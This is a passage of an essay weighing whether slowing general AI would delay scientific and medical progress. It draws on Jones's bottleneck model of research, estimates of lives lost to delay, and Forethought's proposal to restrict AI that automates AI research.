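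Better tools have not been enough to make drug research more productive. Since 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold. Over the same period, DNA sequencing improved a billion-fold and chemists' methods for making large numbers of compounds improved 800-fold.

### An economist's model of slow steps

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns these observations into a model in which research consists of many tasks and progress is a kind of average of how well people and machines do them. Jones uses averages in which the weakest tasks count most. With the harmonic mean, if two tasks both start at 1 and one becomes infinitely good, the average rises only to 2, whereas an ordinary average would become infinite.

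An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields suggests that the harmonic mean is about right for the median field, although it measured differences between people, not machines. Jones, an economist, points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy isn't advancing thousands of times faster than it used to.

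Machines and other equipment account for roughly a third of research spending in official statistics. If all of them became infinitely good, progress would be 1/(1 − 1/3)², or 2.25, times as fast. But this share includes buildings, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks, progress would be at most 1/(1 − 1/6)², or 1.44, times as fast.

This changes the cost of a slowdown. Using the same assumptions, AI that becomes κ times as good at its current tasks speeds up research by

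1/(1 − (1 − 1/√κ)/6)².

If AI becomes ten times as good (κ = 10), research goes 1.27 times as fast. If a ban leaves AI only five times as good, research goes 1.21 times as fast, which is about 5% slower. A biologist whose AI does the same jobs next year, only better, would therefore lose little if a ban slowed AI's improvement.

She would lose much more if the later models could do jobs that people do now. In Jones's model, if infinitely good machines also took over a quarter of researchers' tasks, progress could be up to four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be up to 225 times as fast. So the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them. For a tenfold acceleration, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it is.

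Jones expects very capable AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they are almost entirely thinking. He expects a much smaller speedup in drug development and particle physics. So a ban that slowed general AI progress would hold back mathematicians more than biologists, at least for the next few years. Even in mathematics, though, human understanding may still delay progress. Lean's users checked the Riemann proof in a day, but people may need years to understand it.

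Economists who model the whole economy also find that slow steps hold back the gains. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Chad Jones and Tonetti in which automation raises output only 4% above its normal path after 20 years and 19% after 40. Because tasks in the model depend on each other, the ones that people still do limit the gains. These results depend on such tasks remaining for decades. If AI could also run the laboratory, recruit the patients and satisfy the regulators, the gains would be much less limited.

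### The case that delay costs lives

The medical argument against slowing AI is that people will die of diseases that a faster pace would have cured. The most optimistic estimate of the benefits is Amodei's prediction that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he adds that he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He still asks for a slower pace, so he evidently doesn't think the medical benefits settle the question.

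About 60 million people die each year. According to OpenAI, 74% of them, or about 44 million, die of cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases. If cures that depend on later models could prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 4.4 million more deaths. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and readers can substitute their own.

A ban can delay new drugs even though trials are slow. Suppose scientists could find a drug for some disease in one year with a better model, but need four years with current models. Trials and approval take another eight years in either case, so patients get the drug after nine years if the better model is available now. If a ban delays that model by two years, the scientists can wait for it and finish after 2 + 1 + 8 = 11 years, or start now with a current model and finish after 4 + 8 = 12. Waiting is faster,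 but patients still get the drug two years later than they would without the ban. If current models needed only two years to find the drug, the scientists would start immediately and finish after ten years, and the ban would delay the drug by one year.

In general, a cure is delayed by the extra wait for the better model or by the time that model would have saved, whichever is shorter. The length of the trials makes no difference. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model could therefore delay a cure by at most six weeks, and only if no competitor's model could do the job. If current models will never help to cure a disease, its patients bear the full delay to the better model.

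The argument is therefore strongest for diseases that nobody knows how to approach with current tools, and there is little evidence about how many of those a better model would cure. Drug companies have plenty of candidates, but more than nine in ten that enter trials fail, so it takes about 13 to get one approved drug. A model that doubled the success rate would help patients more than one that found candidates in half the time, but the AI-designed drugs have not yet gone far enough in trials to show whether AI can do this. Agrawal and colleagues also think it is reasonable to discount the forecasts of AI companies' leaders, who may be too optimistic and whose optimism helps them raise money.

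Supporters of a ban can reply that a delay may also save lives, because it leaves more time for safety research. With the invented figure of 4.4 million lives a year and a world population of about 8 billion, a one-year delay would save more lives than would be lost by waiting if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 1,800. Somebody who thinks that risk is 10% and that a year of safety research would cut it to 9% will find the delay worthwhile, but somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million will not. The evidence on drug trials can't settle this disagreement, since it bears only on the number of lives lost by waiting.

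### Could current and specialised models do the job?

Others hope to avoid the choice by slowing general AI while scientists get most of the benefit from existing models and from specialised ones like AlphaFold. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has sketched such a policy. It worries most about AI's ability to do AI research, because that could lead to full recursive self-improvement.

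Under Forethought's proposal, only an international project could carry out very large training runs aimed at AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research or chip design, or lead to other possible catastrophes such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build all other AI, and governments could encourage the most useful kinds with grants, prizes or promises to buy the product in advance. The abilities Forethought wants to encourage include forecasting, policy advice and education, which it hopes would help people keep up with rapid change. It gives AI for cancer screening as an example of generally beneficial AI that governments should permit.

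Some evidence suggests that scientists could do without newer models for a while. Blekhman compares AI to the computers that companies bought in the 1980s with no visible effect on productivity. The gains came more than a decade later, after companies had reorganised their work around what computers were good at. If science follows that pattern, scientists can keep gaining from current models for years. Funding agencies could also decide on grants in four weeks without better AI. AlphaFold's users gained a great deal from a model that can't hold a conversation or improve a language model.

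But specialised models work best when there is a clear quantity to predict and a large collection of examples, as there was for AlphaFold. A scientist who studies a rare disease with 40 known patients has neither. She needs an assistant that can read across fields, notice that a drug for another illness acts on the same pathway, and suggest a cheap test. A general model might help her only a little, but a specialised one would have almost nothing to learn from.

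This matters for the size of the benefit in Jones's model. He treats AlphaFold as an enormous gain on one narrow task that alone did little to speed up drug design as a whole. A set of such tools improves a few research tasks and leaves the rest to people. To get past the limit of 1.44, AI has to take over more of the researchers' own work, such as planning experiments, interpreting odd results and deciding what to try next. A ban would delay the general models that might do that.

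Building specialised models is scientific machine learning, and general models increasingly do part of that work, as ERA did when it wrote forecasting programs for COVID-19. A ban broad enough to stop a general model from building any neural network would make specialised models slower and more expensive to produce. They would also earn less. Companies fund general models because millions of customers use them, and scientists benefit from that spending, whereas a model for one family of enzymes may have a few hundred users. Forethought's grants and advance purchases would therefore probably be necessary.

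Forethought names two risks in its own proposal. The list of forbidden abilities might miss a dangerous one, or somebody might train a permitted model further until it gained a forbidden ability. A reader commenting on the note asks how anyone would define AI that can meaningfully do AI research. Both problems are smaller for a narrow model such as AlphaFold than for a general model that is good at physics and statistics.

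The biologist would notice the difference between the two kinds of model after the design stage. A specialised model could propose 1,000 proteins that might bind the virus, but her laboratory might be able to make and test only 50. To choose them, she would need to know which proteins will be hard to produce in bacteria, which resemble proteins that failed in someone else's experiment, and which she would learn the most from if they didn't work. Today's general models can already help with much of this, so a pause of a year or two might not set her back much. Over ten years, she would probably miss out on models that could run the whole project with her, including some that could suggest a better approach than binding the virus.
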